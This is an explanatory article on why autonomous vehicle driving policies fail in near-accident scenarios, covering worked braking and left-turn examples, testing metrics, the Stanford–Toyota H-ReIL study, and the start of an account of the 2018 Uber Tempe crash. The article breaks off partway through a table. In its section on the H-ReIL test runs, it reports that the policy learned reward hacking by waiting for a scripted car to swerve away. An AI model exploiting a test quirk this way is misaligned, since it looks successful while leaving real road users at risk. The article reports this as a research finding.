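# Why autonomous vehicles fail in near-accident scenarios where small changes flip the outcome, and how such cases are tested

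## What a near-accident scenario is and why its outcome can flip

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or bus that software drives for all or part of a journey. Most such software is a chain of modules. Perception uses measurements from cameras, radar and laser scanners to locate the road and other road users, prediction estimates where those road users will go, planning picks a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Some developers replace most of the chain with one neural network. In either design, the driving policy is the rule that determines what the vehicle does from what it observes.

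Developers train a policy mainly in two ways. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy an expert driver's recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, it drives by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and learns to collect as much reward as possible. The reward might include a small penalty for every second of the trip and a very large one for a collision.

Most kilometres of driving are easy for a driving policy. The difficulty comes in near-accident scenarios, which *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) defines as traffic situations in which an accident is likely. Its examples are passing other cars on a narrow road, turning left across oncoming traffic, yielding in a roundabout and merging onto a highway in a short time. In all of these, small differences decide whether a collision happens.

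Such situations are too rare to test well through ordinary road driving. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang et al., 2021) cites an estimate that a system would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than the average human driver. Testers therefore set up these situations on purpose, mostly in simulators. They call the automated vehicle under test the ego vehicle. They describe a scenario by its settings, such as the speed of an oncoming car, and give every setting an exact value for each run.

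The better tests are closed-loop, so the vehicle's actions change what it meets next. If it brakes late, the gap is smaller an instant later. A replayed recording doesn't respond to the vehicle this way, and Zhong and colleagues point out that simulations built on recorded data soon become unrealistic once the ego vehicle leaves the path the recording car drove. This seriously limits their use for near-accident scenarios, where the aim is to study the effects of small departures.

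### A tenth of a second of delay

For example, an ego vehicle might be travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 24 m ahead. The software takes 0.5 s to detect the obstacle and apply the brakes, and the car covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m in that time. The brakes then slow the car at 7 m/s², which is hard braking. Braking to a stop from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), here 225/14, or 16.1 m. The car therefore needs 23.6 m in total and stops about 40 cm short of the obstacle.

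Now let the delay be 0.6 s. The car covers 9 m before the brakes act and needs 25.1 m in all, so it is 1.07 m short. To find how fast it hits the obstacle, start from the fact that under constant braking the square of the speed falls by 2*a* for every metre travelled. A car that runs out of road *m* metres too early still has the part of its squared speed that those last *m* metres would have removed. Hence:

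impact speed = √(2 × deceleration × missing distance)

With 7 m/s² and 1.07 m this gives 3.9 m/s, or 14 km/h. The same calculation for other delays gives:

| Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Result with the obstacle at 24 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 s | 23.57 m | stops 43 cm short of it |
| 0.52 s | 23.87 m | stops 13 cm short of it |
| 0.53 s | 24.02 m | hits it at 0.5 m/s |
| 0.55 s | 24.32 m | hits it at 2.1 m/s |
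| 0.60 s | 25.07 m | hits it at 3.9 m/s |
| 0.70 s | 26.57 m | hits it at 6.0 m/s |

The outcome changes from stopping to hitting at a delay of about 0.529 s. The first tenth of a second beyond that point adds 4.6 m/s of impact speed, and the next tenth adds only 1.9 m/s. This is because impact speed grows with the square root of the missing distance, a curve whose slope is infinite at zero and then flattens out. A car that is 1 cm short of road hits at 0.4 m/s, one that is 10 cm short hits at 1.2 m/s, and one that is a full metre short hits at 3.7 m/s. Other changes can also flip the outcome. With the delay back at 0.5 s, driving about 0.6 km/h faster is enough for contact.

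In every row of the table, the right action is to brake immediately and as hard as possible. The rows differ only in how soon the car brakes. This is sensitivity to the action, meaning that a small change in what the vehicle does changes the outcome.

### How close was it?

The usual measure of closeness is time to collision. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, trace it to a 1972 paper by Hayward, who defined it as the time until two road users would collide if each kept to its present course. On a straight approach, it equals the gap divided by the closing speed. In the example, it starts at 24/15 = 1.6 s whatever the delay, falls as the car approaches, and rises again if the braking succeeds. With the 0.5 s delay, it reaches a minimum of 0.35 s.

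Many testers call a run a near miss when this minimum drops below a threshold, but their thresholds vary. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a study of truck software, uses 1.5 s. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) calls a run a "near-crash" only at or below 0.5 s on a variant of the measure, and treats such runs as marking the limit of the vehicle's safe performance.

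A threshold on time to collision misses some dangers because the measure is infinite whenever the gap between two cars is not closing. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) found that the gap was not closing in 51.2% of the car-following moments it examined. It then calculated what would happen in those moments if the leading car braked while the follower kept accelerating for a reaction time before braking too. The cars collided in 7.6% of them. *iPrism*, by Cui, Jha and colleagues, also criticizes time to collision for warning late. Its alternative measure tracks escape routes, meaning all the future paths that would still take the ego vehicle safely past everyone else, and the hazard becomes acute when none remains. Across 4,810 simulated scenarios, this measure gave an average of 3.69 s of warning before an accident, against 0.83 s for time to collision. The comparison was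 made by the new measure's inventors, though the difference is large.

Davis and colleagues instead call an event a close encounter if no crash occurred but the next weaker evasive action would have led to one. This sense of near miss is more useful for studying flips because it identifies runs that ended without a collision but would have ended in one after a small change. The change need not be in braking force. Tarko's definition of a traffic conflict, as *Identification of Failure-Caused Traffic Conflicts in Tracking Systems* summarises it, is based on a late response, so it fits the table above directly.

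Such events happen in real traffic. Davis and colleagues reconstructed the movements of five pairs of cars from video of a Minnesota freeway. In the tightest case, the following driver braked at an estimated 5.3 m/s², when avoiding a crash required at least 5.2 m/s². Each estimate has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 m/s², so the true margin is uncertain. A more reliable measure is the probability of a crash if the driver had braked the way surprised drivers did in earlier experiments, which was about 14%. The same analysis covered three drivers who did crash, and they had mostly braked harder than those who didn't, so hard braking alone is a poor measure of how well someone was driving.

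Testers can also grade a scenario's difficulty before running it, using the minimum braking that would avoid a collision. For scenarios in which another car cuts in, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases the grade on the deceleration the ego vehicle would need. The scale runs from trivial to "infeasible", which covers cases that need harder braking than any human driver in the paper's recordings achieved. In the example above, a car that has not begun to brake after 0.6 s has 15 m left and would need 7.5 m/s², more than its brakes deliver. Braking a tenth of a second earlier could have prevented the collision, so anyone judging whether a collision was avoidable has to specify the moment from which they are judging it.

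### Half a metre per second of oncoming speed

An ego vehicle waits to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The oncoming car is 50 m from the point where the two paths cross. The turn takes 3.5 s, long enough for a car accelerating from rest at 2 m/s² to cover 12.25 m, a plausible distance for clearing one lane. If the oncoming car travels at 14 m/s, it arrives after 3.57 s and the turn is just possible. At 14.5 m/s, it arrives after 3.45 s, while the ego vehicle is still in the way.

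The two approach speeds differ by 1.8 km/h, but the right action is to go in one case and wait in the other. This is sensitivity to the situation, where a small change in the scene changes which action is right. Cao and colleagues call the point where this happens a phase transition and regard it as a main obstacle for learned policies.

People often confuse the two sensitivities, partly because one scene can contain both. Suppose the oncoming car is travelling at 14 m/s, so turning is the right decision, but the ego vehicle accelerates at 1.9 m/s² instead of the planned 2 m/s². The turn then takes 3.59 s and ends in a collision because the execution was slightly weak. If the oncoming car were travelling at 14.5 m/s, turning would be the wrong decision, and accelerating exactly as planned would not prevent a collision.

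In the braking example, more braking is always at least as good as less. Davis and colleagues assume in their model that a stronger evasive action never causes a crash that a weaker one would have avoided. This assumption fails for a car that has started a left turn. Carrying on and never starting might both have been safe, but braking halfway across is a compromise between them that leaves the car stopped in the oncoming lane.

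The collisions also differ in speed. Just past the boundary in the braking example, the car hits the obstacle at walking pace or less. In the left turn, any contact with an oncoming car that does not slow down happens at that car's full 14.5 m/s.

Traffic engineers studied this problem long before driving software existed. In *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960) showed that if the amber phase is too short, there is a stretch of road from which a driver who sees the light change can neither stop comfortably nor get through in time. *VISTA-DZ* (2026) still describes this "dilemma zone" in the same terms. At 15 m/s, with a one-second reaction time and comfortable braking at 3 m/s², a car needs 52.5 m to stop. During a 3 s amber, it can reach the stop line from at most 45 m away, so a driver between 45 and 52.5 m away can do neither. A 4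 s amber extends that distance to 60 m, so a driver between 52.5 and 60 m away can either stop comfortably or reach the line in time.

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on the same choice, with a simulated car approaching a light at 5 m/s and an amber phase of 4 s. It chose correctly between stopping and driving through in all 40 test cases. At that speed, a car 10 m from the line could either stop with gentle braking of 1.25 m/s² or reach the line with two seconds of amber left. A switch from stopping to going at that distance would be harmless, because an abrupt change in behaviour is dangerous only where one of the two actions is unsafe.

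A switch between outcomes can matter even when neither is dangerous. *Optimal Driving Under Traffic Signal Uncertainty* (2022), which computes the lowest-cost way to approach a signal, finds that the cost of the best plan can jump at the boundary between cars that can still get through and cars that must wait for the next green. A car one metre farther back can have to wait through an entire red phase.

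*Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) gives a reason to doubt that better decision-making can eliminate the problem, whether a person or a machine is driving. In its example, a driver approaches a railway crossing without a guard. A driver who reaches the stop sign early enough is across the track when the train comes, and one who reaches it late is still waiting in front of the track. If the car's position when the train comes depends continuously on when it reached the sign, then some arrival times in between leave it on the track. A rule such as "when unsure, stop" does not help, since the driver must still decide whether the situation counts as unsure. Random disturbances do not help either, because they push cars into these dangerous cases about as often as out of them.

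The argument proves that the band exists but not how wide it is. Lamport conceded that accidents of this kind might happen "once in an eon or once a year", and noted that in a well-designed circuit the chance of still being undecided falls exponentially with the time allowed. Indecision alone therefore probably causes a negligible share of crashes for a computer that decides many times a second. His other example is more useful in practice. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road must pass left or right of it, but can always avoid hitting it by slowing down enough to stop first. A car waiting to turn left is also protected by being able to stop, but only until it enters the oncoming lane.

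### Where a flip can arise

Physics alone can flip the outcome. Both worked examples assume perfect knowledge, yet a small change still flips the outcome because brakes, tyres and engines have limits.

Errors in perception and decision-making can also cause failures. In the left turn with the oncoming car at 14 m/s, a one-metre margin would disappear if the autonomous vehicle overestimated the car's distance by a metre or underestimated its speed by 2%. Software faults can also depend on small differences in position. Liu and colleagues found that Autoware sometimes froze in a small roundabout after another car edged in. The Autoware vehicle replanned its path and then stayed stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in one particular relative position, so a fixed set of test cases could easily have missed the fault. The developers later fixed it.

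More information does not reliably move a learned policy to the safe side, either. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) tested how seeing a pedestrian changed the results of six driving policies on recorded street scenes. When it changed the result, it turned a collision into a clean pass about as often as the reverse. For the policy DiffusionDrive, 9 collisions became clean passes and 5 clean passes became collisions. These numbers are small, and the test was not closed-loop, so a policy had no chance to correct a bad plan a moment later. Still, one would hope that seeing a pedestrian would prevent far more collisions than it caused.

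The reactions of other road users can also change the outcome. In the left turn at 14.5 m/s, the collision is avoided if the oncoming car covers 75 cm less than it otherwise would. If the oncoming driver notices after one second, slowing at 0.24 m/s² is enough, which would probably only require easing off the accelerator. *CounterScene* (2026) takes a recorded merge in which a car from a side road yielded and the ego vehicle passed safely, then removes the yielding and gets a crash. The recording looked like evidence that the ego vehicle drove safely, but the crash was avoided because the other driver yielded.

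Often no single road user determines the outcome. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, object to models in which one driver acts and the other merely responds. In their model, each driver has a plan and a belief about what the other will do, and changes the plan only when the perceived risk passes a personal threshold. The driver with the lower threshold gives way early, and the other benefits by carrying on. The model produced plausible merging in simulation, but they left a quantitative comparison with human drivers for later. If they are right about the mechanism, a slight difference in caution between two drivers can decide who goes first, and a test with traffic that never reacts will misidentify some of the conditions under which the outcome flips.

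### The outcome boundary

The settings of a scenario form a space with one dimension for each setting. For a given vehicle, scenarios in some regions of that space end safely, and scenarios in others end in failure. The line between these regions is the outcome boundary. In the braking example, where the settings are delay and speed, it is the curve along which the stopping distance is exactly 24 m.

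Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, mapped such a boundary for a simulated car that comes upon slow traffic in a bend. They varied the car's speed, the speed of the last vehicle in the queue, and the angle that the car's radar covers. The car crashed at 47.27 km/h with the queue moving at 15.76 km/h and a radar angle of 11.36 degrees, but not at 46.97 km/h, 15.30 km/h and 13.33 degrees. Widening the car's radar moves the boundary even when the road and the queue stay the same. The researchers estimated the boundary by training a statistical classifier on runs chosen by two different sampling methods. With about a hundred runs each, the two estimates differed noticeably. With a thousand each, the largest difference was less than a third as large.

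Every vehicle has an outcome boundary. No car travelling at 15 m/s can stop for an obstacle one metre ahead, and any properly working one can stop for an obstacle 200 m ahead, so the outcome must change somewhere in between. Better brakes or faster software can move this boundary but cannot remove it. Two almost identical runs, one safe and one ending in a crash, are therefore not enough to show a defect. The tester also needs to know where the boundary lies compared with where it would be for a good driver or a better system, and whether the vehicle acts correctly near it.

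*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) distinguishes whether a vehicle attempts a passage, whether it gets through without contact, and whether it should have tried. The answers can differ for the same car. Because repeated runs of one test can end differently, the paper sets the attempt boundary where the vehicle tries the passage half the time, and the success boundary where it gets through half the time. A car that stops in front of a gap too narrow for it has driven correctly, even though it hasn't completed its route. If it scrapes through instead, it has made progress but misjudged where its success boundary lies.

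## The 2020 Stanford and Toyota experiments on driving near an accident

In the left-turn example, a correct policy turns when the oncoming car travels at 14 m/s and waits when it travels at 14.5 m/s, so its action has to change completely somewhere between those speeds. Cao and colleagues, from Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute, claimed that the two usual training methods, imitation learning and reinforcement learning, cannot produce such a change because they yield policies whose actions vary smoothly with the situation. At a phase transition, a smooth policy does something between the two right actions. The group also thought that both methods train on too few of the rare, risky moments. They designed five near-accident scenarios and a training method meant to handle the abrupt change in action.

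### Five scenarios in two simulators

Each scenario puts the ego vehicle near another car, which the researchers programmed to make a collision more likely:

- **Cross traffic:** the ego vehicle crosses an intersection while a building hides the other car.
- **Halting car:** the ego vehicle follows a car that occasionally stops abruptly.
- **Wrong direction:** a car coming the other way cuts into the ego vehicle's lane.
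- **Unprotected turn:** the ego vehicle turns left while a truck hides the oncoming car.
- **Merge:** the ego vehicle tries to slip in between two cars, and the rear one may accelerate hard to close the gap.

Every scenario also has an easy version, in which the other car is absent or cannot hit the ego vehicle. Each simulated run used the easy or the difficult version with equal probability, and random noise shifted the starting positions of both cars. In the easy runs, a policy that always drives very slowly loses time without gaining any safety.

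The group wrote the first simulator, CARLO. It draws traffic in two dimensions, treats each car as a point mass, and gives the policy the other car's position and speed directly, with some noise, unless something hides that car. The second, CARLA, is an open-source simulator with realistic streets, where the policy works from camera images. In four of the scenarios, a detection network first reduced each image to white boxes on a black background, one for each car. The merging scenario used the full images because the other car often drives alongside and is only partly in view. CARLO takes much less computation to run. Cao and colleagues recorded 80,000 demonstration runs there for each driving style they wanted to copy, and only 100 in CARLA.

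### How a smooth policy handles a jump

Mathematicians call a policy π *L*-Lipschitz if its actions in two situations *x* and *y* never differ by more than *L* times the distance between the situations:

|π(*x*) − π(*y*)| ≤ *L* · |*x* − *y*|

Suppose the right action jumps by *D*. If the policy acts correctly at *x* on one side of the jump and at *y* on the other, its actions differ by *D*, so *x* and *y* must be at least *D*/*L* apart. Between *x* and *y*, the policy passes through every intermediate action.

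A neural network could in principle be very steep, so *L* need not be small. One reason it might be small is a shortage of training examples near the jump. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) fitted ordinary networks to functions with jumps and found that the networks passed through every intermediate value between the nearest training samples on either side of a jump.

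In the left turn, going means accelerating at 2 m/s² and waiting means not accelerating, so *D* is 2 m/s². The right action changes at an oncoming speed of 50/3.5 = 14.29 m/s. Suppose the closest demonstrations show the ego vehicle going when the oncoming speed is 14 m/s and waiting when it is 14.5 m/s, and the network joins them with a straight line. Its acceleration then falls by 4 m/s² for each extra m/s of oncoming speed, so the band is 2/4 = 0.5 m/s wide. At the midpoint, 14.25 m/s, the ego vehicle pulls out at 1 m/s² and has covered 6.2 m of the 12.25 m it needs when the oncoming car arrives.

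Some of the in-between actions are harmless. If the lane is 3.5 m wide and the ego vehicle is 4.75 m long and starts 4 m short of the lane, it enters the lane after moving 4 m and has left it after 12.25 m. With the straight-line policy, it is in the lane when the oncoming car arrives if that car's speed is between about 14.02 and 14.34 m/s. The outcome therefore flips twice as the oncoming speed rises, from a completed turn to a collision, and then to a car that has moved forward but not entered the lane. A policy that switched abruptly at 14.29 m/s would have no collisions. Closer demonstrations shrink the dangerous band roughly in proportion, so if they were 0.05 m/s apart instead of 0.5 m/s, the band would be about 0.03 m/s wide.

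This calculation treats the turn as a single decision, but a real policy chooses a new action many times a second, which makes hesitation much less dangerous. A car that pulls out at 1 m/s² and can brake at 7 m/s² can stop short of the lane at any time in its first 2.6 s, so hesitation becomes dangerous only if it lasts that long. But repeated decisions cannot remove the band completely if the policy is continuous. The ego vehicle's position when the oncoming car arrives still depends continuously on the oncoming car's speed, so Lamport's railway-crossing argument applies.

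Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result of this kind for steering around an obstacle. The possible starting positions can be pictured as a loop of string around the obstacle, which a continuous policy moves without cutting. If every car has to finish in one goal region away from the obstacle, the whole string must end up there, which is impossible without passing over the obstacle. At least one starting position therefore leads to a collision, however the policy was trained. If the starting positions do not surround the obstacle, a continuous policy can stay safe by always passing on the same side, even when the other way is much shorter. In the left turn, the equivalent policy is to always wait.

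The Stanford and Toyota researchers started a simulated car 1 cm to the left of an obstacle's centre line, exactly on the line, and 1 cm to the right. A policy designed to switch abruptly between actions steered decisively to one side, while a continuous policy blended left and right steering near the centre and broke the safety limits. In a second task, where a vehicle approached from the left and the ego vehicle had to pass first or yield, the continuous policies blended accelerating with braking. A small mobile robot driving at 0.3 m/s under a continuous policy hit a box in its path when it started from the middle.

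The starting positions that led to a crash in the simulation covered less than a centimetre, so the continuous policy looked safe in ordinary tests with random starts. This supports the smoothness argument, but a policy that crashes often is probably failing for some other reason as well. If starting positions were spread evenly over a metre, fewer than one run in a hundred would begin in such a narrow band.

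### Timid, aggressive and a switch between them

Cao and colleagues called their method H-ReIL, for hierarchical reinforcement and imitation learning. It starts from an aggressive driver, who goes fast and often collides, and a timid driver, who slows down at the slightest risk. For four scenarios, the researchers programmed both drivers with rules that differed in reaction time, acceleration and willingness to take risks. For the merging scenario, a person drove in both styles.

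A neural network then learns the two styles by imitation, with a separate output branch for each. Training minimises the average absolute difference between the network's action and the demonstrator's. Within one style, similar situations call for similar actions, so a network whose actions change gradually with the situation does well.

A second network then learns by reinforcement when to use each style. Every few time steps, it selects the timid or the aggressive branch based on the scene, and that branch drives until the next choice. Because the network must select one branch or the other, a small change in the scene can switch the branch and abruptly change the car's action, even though each branch is smooth. Choosing only every few steps also leaves fewer decisions in each run, which makes it easier to learn which ones led to a crash.

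The reward has two parts, a small penalty for every time step and a very large one for a collision. It needs no term for comfort because the demonstrators already drive smoothly. The researchers balanced the penalties so that the second network could not settle on one style. That makes sense for a study of switching, but it also means the reward favors switching, so the comparison of average rewards is weaker evidence for the method than the collision rates and completion times.

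Switching at random between the aggressive driving style, which gives too much weight to time, and the timid one, which gives too much weight to safety, does not necessarily balance the two, so the car may need to learn when to switch. Cao and colleagues showed this with a four-state decision problem. Keeping either style throughout earns nothing, well-timed switching earns one point per step, and any random switching risks a two-point penalty for using the wrong style at the wrong moment. Random switching therefore does worse than never switching. The left turn has the same structure, because an aggressive start followed by timid braking leaves the car in the oncoming lane. If the car tosses a coin every half second, it completes a 3.5 s turn without interruption once in 128 attempts on average.

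The researchers also proved that random switching can beat both driving styles, but only if each style alone does almost as badly as the worst possible sequence of choices. The best possible switching policy does at least as well as either style, because it can keep one style throughout, but training may not find that policy.

### What the test runs showed

The researchers compared H-ReIL with four alternatives: the timid style alone, the aggressive style alone, random switching, and plain imitation of a mixture of timid and aggressive demonstrations. They averaged the results over 100 test runs for each policy and scenario.

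In CARLA, H-ReIL's average reward was the best or close to the best in all five scenarios. It collided less often than the aggressive policy, random switching and the policy trained on mixed demonstrations, and about as often as the timid policy. It finished sooner than the timid policy and the one trained on mixed demonstrations, and took about as long as random switching. Cao and colleagues chart the collision rates and average completion times without giving the values, so these comparisons show only how the policies rank.

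A hundred runs is a small sample for comparing collision rates. The collision rate counts only the difficult version of each scenario, which would be about 50 runs if the tests drew the versions evenly. With 50 runs each, a policy that crashes 10% of the time is hard to tell apart from one that crashes 20% of the time, because chance often produces a gap of that size. A policy that appears about as safe as the timid style could therefore have a substantially different collision rate.

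The results in CARLO, the simpler simulator, were less favourable. The researchers plotted the ego vehicle's speed against its position in the halting-car and wrong-direction scenarios, and found that H-ReIL switched to the timid style on the risky stretch of road and drove faster elsewhere. It was faster overall than the mixed imitation but had a comparable number of accidents.

In the wrong-direction scenario, H-ReIL also learned to slow down until the other car swerved off the road, as it was programmed to do. The researchers called this reward hacking, or collecting reward by exploiting a quirk of the test. A real driver in the wrong lane may not swerve away.

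They also asked 49 people, recruited online, to rate recorded merges on a scale from 1 to 7. The recordings included 18 drives from each of four policies, excluding random switching. Participants rated H-ReIL higher than each of the other three, by a margin that chance would produce less than once in 200 times. This is good evidence that people liked how the car merged, but weaker evidence about safety, because viewers can judge safety only from the drives they see.

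### The jump or the mixed demonstrations

Cao and colleagues attributed the failures of the mixed imitation policy partly to its inability to follow phase transitions. But the policy was also handicapped by learning from two drivers who disagreed, with no input to indicate which one it was copying.

Suppose that in the same left-turn scene, half the demonstrations accelerate at 2 m/s² and half wait. A network that minimises the squared error learns the average, 1 m/s², which neither group of drivers would choose. This can happen far from any phase transition. For example, turning is safe when the oncoming car is travelling at 13 m/s, but a timid driver might still wait, and averaging that driver with one who turns again produces a start that is too weak.

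The researchers used an absolute-error loss for H-ReIL, which is smallest at the median of the demonstrations, not the mean. If the two styles are equally common, every acceleration from 0 to 2 m/s² has the same average error, but a slight majority for one style makes that style's acceleration the best answer. If the mixed imitation used the same loss, it could have copied one driver in some scenes and the other in very similar scenes.

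A cleaner experiment would have trained a plain imitation learning model on a single expert who switches driving modes at the right moment. The demonstrations would then include the abrupt switch without any disagreement between experts. H-ReIL's successful drives could have served as the demonstrations.

Florence and colleagues ran a similar test with a simulated particle instead of a car. Their expert steered the particle towards one goal and, once it was close, switched abruptly to a second. The expert always chose the same action in the same state. Trained on 2,000 demonstrations, an ordinary network succeeded 95% of the time in spaces of up to 8 dimensions, while a different type of policy, which can represent abrupt switches sharply, did so in up to 16. An abrupt switch alone therefore makes imitation harder, but an ordinary network can still learn it if the problem is small enough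 for the number of examples.

Removing the disagreement can also help. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary regression, which outputs one action, with generative policies, which turn random noise into an action in several steps. In one comparison on robot tasks, they replaced human demonstrations with demonstrations from a policy that always acts the same way in the same state. Regression's success rate rose from 58% to 64%, while the generative policy's fell from 78% to 72%. The gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so disagreement in the data could explain part of it, but not all.

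The same experiments suggest that ordinary networks need not be smooth, so the claim that imitation learning cannot produce rapid changes is too strong. When observations have many dimensions, as camera images do, two demonstrations almost never start from exactly the same observation. A network can then fit both by changing its action steeply between them. Pan and colleagues measured how much the action changed for a small change in the observation, and it changed more under regression than under the generative policy in all five of their comparisons. On a block-pushing task, for example, the figures were 0.90 for regression and 0.45 for the generative policy. But steep changes only help in the right place, and a network that has learned from two conflicting drivers might change its action because of a shadow or a parked car rather than the gap in traffic.

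The amount of data matters too. Cao and colleagues attribute some of the failures in CARLA to too few demonstrations. In CARLO, with 800 times as many demonstrations, the mixed imitation policy had about as many accidents as H-ReIL in the two scenarios they examined closely. But CARLO is also simpler and doesn't require the policy to interpret images, so the extra data may not fully explain the result.

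A tester could have distinguished these explanations by raising the oncoming car's speed from 12 to 16 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s and recording the autonomous car's acceleration each time. Weak acceleration should appear only in a narrow band around 14.29 m/s if smoothness is the cause, but wherever the two drivers disagree if conflicting demonstrations are the cause. Cao and colleagues instead varied the starting positions at random and averaged the results, which hides the difference. They also designed all five scenarios by hand, with programmed cars, so their results don't show how common such situations are in traffic.

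### Small errors that grow

A policy that copies its expert almost perfectly can also fail through compounding error. A small error puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar position, where its next error is likely to be larger.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that compounding error can be severe even under favorable conditions, with smooth experts and stable systems, in which the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves. For some of these systems, every smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in use that grows at least in proportion to 1.05*ᴴ* times the unavoidable training error, where *H* is the number of decisions, until it reaches a ceiling. For some unstable systems, the growth is 2*ᴴ* for every kind of policy that learns only from recorded demonstrations.

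Their simplified example shows how smoothness causes the problem. Let *x* be the current error and *u* the policy's correction. The next error is either ρ*x* + *u* or −ρ*x* + *u*, with ρ greater than 1, and the policy cannot learn which from the demonstrations. Close to zero, a smooth policy behaves like *u* = *kx* for some fixed *k*. Each step then multiplies the size of the error by |ρ + *k*| in the first case and |ρ − *k*| in the second, and at least one of these factors is ρ or greater. With ρ = 1.05, choosing *k* = −1.05 removes the error at once in the first case but multiplies it by 2.1 per step in the second. A policy that switches abruptly between the two corrections, depending on the size of the error, can handle both cases.

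At ten decisions a second, a 3.5 s left turn has 35 decisions, so growth of 1.05 times per decision compounds to a factor of about 5.5 (1.05³⁵). Over a 20 s drive the factor would be about 17,000, although the ceiling would stop the growth before it got that large. These are worst cases in specially constructed systems, and there is no evidence that a car in traffic behaves like them. In a manoeuvre as short as the left turn, even the 1.05 rate would matter only if the car were already close to the boundary.

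Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on one of their constructed systems. As training continued, the policies' error on held-out expert data fell, but their error in closed-loop use rose. A developer who checked only the error on expert data would have kept training and made the policies worse in closed-loop use.

H-ReIL has some protection because its switch learns in the simulator from the results of its own choices, but its two driving styles are not trained this way. The timid style copies a driver who was already going slowly, so it may have few relevant examples when the switch selects it at the aggressive driver's speed.

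One remedy is action chunking, in which the policy plans several actions and carries them all out before taking a new observation. In experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues, this avoided the exponential growth. A follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), recommends both chunking and adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data show how the expert recovers. It finds that further queries to the expert are unnecessary.

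Chunking is risky near an accident because it delays the car's reactions. A chunk of eight actions at ten per second commits the car to a fixed plan for 0.8 s, and in the braking example an extra delay of 0.03 s was enough to cause a collision. Adding noise avoids this delay, but doing so close to other cars is reasonable only in a simulator.

### Policies that can represent several actions

Other researchers have changed the form of the policy so that its output can jump. The policy that did better in Florence and colleagues' particle test is implicit, meaning that its network scores every possible action rather than outputting one directly. The car takes the action with the lowest score. In the left turn, the scores could have two dips, one at waiting and one at full acceleration. As the oncoming car's speed rises, the dip at waiting deepens until it is the lower of the two. The chosen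 action then jumps from full acceleration to waiting, even though every score has changed smoothly. Zou and colleagues proposed a similar method with a few candidate actions and a weight for each.

Implicit policies have proved difficult to train. Ta, Cousineau and colleagues (2022) at the Toyota Research Institute reported a gap between the policies' theoretical appeal and their behaviour in practice in *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies*, which aimed to clarify confusing details in the earlier work.

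Diffusion policies, a more recent alternative, refine random noise into an action in several steps, so different noise could lead to different actions in the same scene. Researchers expected this to preserve distinct options instead of averaging them.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, found that a policy trained equally on two good options often does not use both. Their robot had to turn a T-shaped block by 180 degrees, and pushing it clockwise or anticlockwise worked equally well. They balanced the training data by pairing every demonstration with its mirror image. All ten policies they trained still settled on one direction, which they used in 97.6% of runs on average, and eight never used the other direction in 50 runs. The preferred direction differed from policy to policy, so the task itself did not favour one.

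The researchers explain this by averaging that returns during the refinement process. Training mixes random noise into the demonstrated actions, and with enough noise, a clockwise push and an anticlockwise one look alike. The network then predicts something close to their average and has to separate them again as the noise falls. The researchers compared the trained networks with an exact calculation from the same demonstrations. At the noise level where the two options begin to separate, the networks responded to the difference only 5.6% as strongly as the exact calculation did. Small biases from training then pushed almost every run the same way.

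They improved this by pairing each training action with nearby noise, so that different starting noise leads towards different actions. The networks' reaction rose to about 45% of the exact value, and on three two-option tasks the neglected option became 6 to 14.6 times as common.

A robot that can push either way succeeds even if it splits evenly between the two, but in the left turn with the oncoming car at 14.5 m/s, a policy that goes half the time crashes half the time. The policy's choice has to depend on the oncoming car's speed and change at the right value. A policy that keeps both options available still needs a way to choose between them, and H-ReIL uses its switch for this.

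## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the effect of changing object labels

In the simpler of the two Stanford and Toyota simulators, the policy received the other car's position and speed directly. On a real road, the software must first determine what is ahead and where it is going. In the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, Uber's software failed to do this for more than four seconds, and rules that engineers had written made the failure worse.

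On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its automated driving system in a modified Volvo XC90, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car was driving itself north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph (20 m/s) as Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road from the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings.

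### From first detection to impact

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 s before impact, about 107 m ahead. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 s later. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. The last column of the table estimates, from the recorded speeds, the constant braking needed from the time in each row to stop the car before the point of impact.

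| Time before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | vehicle | none | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | other | stationary | 2.0 m/s² |
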